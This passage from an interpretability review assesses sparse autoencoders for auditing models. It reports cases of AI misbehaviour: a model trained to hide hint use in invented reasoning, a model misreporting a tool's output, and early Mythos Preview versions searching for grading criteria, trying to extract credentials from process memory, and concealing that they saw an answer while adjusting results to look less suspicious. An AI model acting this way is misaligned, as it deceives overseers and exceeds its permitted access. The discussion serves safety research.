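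If fine-tuning adds a feature that the surrogate lacks, the reconstruction error will probably grow, which researchers can measure. But if fine-tuning gives an existing feature a new use, the error can stay just as low while the old description of the feature becomes wrong. For instance, a feature for notes in brackets might begin to make the model copy any answer in the note.

Singhal and Kumar (*Believe it or Not*, 2026) tried to use increases in reconstruction error to detect when a model conceals how it reached its answers. They trained Gemma 3 1B with reinforcement learning to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions and to invent reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then applied cross-layer transcoders that Google had fitted to the original Gemma. Fine-tuning had presumably added computation where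 the transcoders failed to reconstruct the new model's activations.

The new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two transcoder features that had been inactive in the original model were active on every prompt tested, so they may be part of the hiding mechanism. But the transcoders could not distinguish the use of hints from harmless changes in format. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth as large as the total change from fine-tuning.

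This also weakens another of Singhal and Kumar's conclusions. They treat the very similar change in reconstruction error for correct and incorrect hints (r = 0.971) as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content. However, a change in format would affect both kinds of prompt and could produce much of this correlation by itself. The old surrogate helped show where the model had changed, but it could not establish whether the change was dangerous.

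Companies face a similar problem during training, when they fit an SAE to one snapshot of a model and use it on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that reconstruction error and the number of active features remained stable across snapshots. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during training. Stable reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that a feature still does what it did before.

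### What Anthropic concluded from its audits

In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. SAE features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

An attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's output. Deception features became active after the model had written the answer, which suggests they were a response to the false report, not its cause. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hmm, are you sure?", so it seemed to represent the report as doubtful.

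The SAE provided a useful lead, but the most obvious interpretation of it was probably wrong. The corrected interpretation is also somewhat uncertain, because the graph supporting it comes from another surrogate and Anthropic describes no intervention on Opus 4.6 to test it. The model's replies as the user test the original model, but they are evidence about what it represented after writing 491, not about why it wrote that number.

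Anthropic used SAE features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview on a large scale. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts where a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model then grouped the transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria. Reviewers could confirm the search by reading the transcript, so this finding does not depend on the feature's label being correct.

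Anthropic tested some of the features by steering, that is, by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it from them. In one case, a user asked an early version of the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to do so. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during this search.

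The search became less common whether the feature was strengthened or weakened. With the feature strengthened, the model more often refused to continue, and with it weakened, the model tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more frequent, while stronger steering reduced it. The label described the situation reasonably well, but nobody could have predicted these effects from it alone. A developer who suppressed every feature with an alarming name might remove some of the model's caution.

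Anthropic's evidence is weaker for two transcripts in which early versions of Mythos Preview seemed to cover up wrongdoing. In one, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database. It submitted that answer without disclosing this, and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. The concealment is clear from the model's written reasoning, even without the features. Anthropic uses the features to support a further claim about how the model viewed its excuses, since features for rationalizing theft were active when it described its actions as unintentional.

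Anthropic describes no steering experiment for these two cases. It supports its interpretation with an "activation verbalizer", a language model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic acknowledges that this model can invent details. The two methods agree, but neither shows that the features caused the cover-up. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version of the model.

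The report on Mythos Preview also uses emotion vectors, which are directions that Anthropic found by comparing activations on stories about characters with different emotions. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that Anthropic doesn't report both SAE features and emotion vectors for the episodes most relevant to alignment. Readers therefore can't check whether the two methods support the same interpretation of those episodes.

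### Whether the leads are worth the effort

Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of the test of harmful intent. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' disappointing results on steering models and removing knowledge from them. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They still think SAEs are useful for investigating mysterious failures, and they don't recommend that everyone stop working on them.

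Some of the disagreement is about what SAEs were supposed to achieve. Many researchers hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, which they could then search for anything dangerous. Marks agrees that SAEs have not produced such a list, but never thought one was necessary. Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. One of the DeepMind researchers similarly compares SAEs to clustering, which can suggest hypotheses about data without finding its true categories.

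They disagree more about which problems interpretability could solve. Marks attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. Marks thinks most of the rest comes from controlling a known problem when no available data isolate it. For example, if every nurse in a classifier's training data is a woman and every professor is a man, the labels don't indicate that the classifier should ignore gender, but someone who can recognize its gender features could remove them. This argument doesn't depend on SAEs being the best way to discover the problem. However, deleting gendered words also worked well on the real task Marks had in mind, so that task was easier than it had seemed.

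Simple methods may become less effective as models get better at hiding their behaviour, and several of these researchers see this as a reason to continue with interpretability. AuditBench gives little reason to expect current interpretability tools to work better than simple methods at that point. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and tools that read or edit activations were 3.8 points worse on average. Barez and colleagues also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

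Imperfect surrogates are easiest to justify when researchers can quickly check a lead on the original model. They did this when they predicted mistakes from a bracket-counting circuit, suppressed the features behind the advice to call 911, and read the transcripts that Mythos Preview's features had flagged. A wrong lead then wastes some time but doesn't leave a false conclusion in place. To be worth the effort of fitting, a surrogate should also produce leads that easier methods would miss. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the flagged transcripts reviewers would have found without SAE features. AuditBench made this kind of comparison for planted behaviours and found that SAEs added little.
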